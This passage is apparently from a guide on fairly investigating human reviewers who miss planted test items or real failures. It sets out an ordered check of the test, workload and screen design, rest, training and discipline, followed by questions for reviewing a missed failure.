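Suppose a reviewer at the payments company catches 21 of her 30 items. The safety manager should first protect the company by having someone recheck her recent high-value approvals, since she may have missed real errors too. Then she looks for the cause, in this order:

1. The test. Were the items harder than usual, or was one of them wrong? A second batch of 30 would show whether the score was bad luck.
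2. Workload and design. How many requests did she have, and what else was she doing? Do her colleagues miss the same items? If seven of her nine misses involved bank details that appear only after an extra click, the developer should move the details.
3. Rest. If most of the misses came in the last two hours of her shift, she needs shorter sessions or a change of task.
4. Training. If she missed one kind of error at every hour of the day, she may not know how to recognise it. She should practise on examples and try new ones a few weeks later.
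5. Discipline. This is for things she chose to do, such as passing on test answers or approving requests with a script. A low score alone is never enough.

The order matters because the early steps are easy to check and often affect everyone. If the manager starts with retraining, the reviewer will spend a day learning to find bank details that the screen still hides. Some people will still score badly after the first four steps. Moving them to other work may then be fair, but it shouldn't be a punishment, because they may have tried as hard as anyone.

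### Questions after a missed failure

When an operator misses a real failure, the review should establish what she could have seen before it asks why she didn't see it.

- When did the first usable sign appear, and where?
- How often was she supposed to check, who set that interval, and did she keep to it?
- What else was she doing at the time, and who gave her that work?
- How long was it since she had last seen a failure of this kind, real or planted?
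- Had the machine, the screen or the staffing changed recently?
- Had test results, logs or colleagues given any warning, and who received it?
- Would other operators have caught it?

When an operator misses a fault, managers usually show the case to an experienced colleague, who spots the fault in seconds, and they conclude that the operator was careless. This is a poor test, because the colleague knows that something is wrong and has only one case to look at. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues also found a larger share of the cancers when half of the cases had one.

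A fairer test is to plant the failure the operator missed in several colleagues' ordinary work, among hundreds of routine cases. If six out of ten miss it, the operator did no worse than most of them, and the company has a fault that its reviewers will probably miss again.
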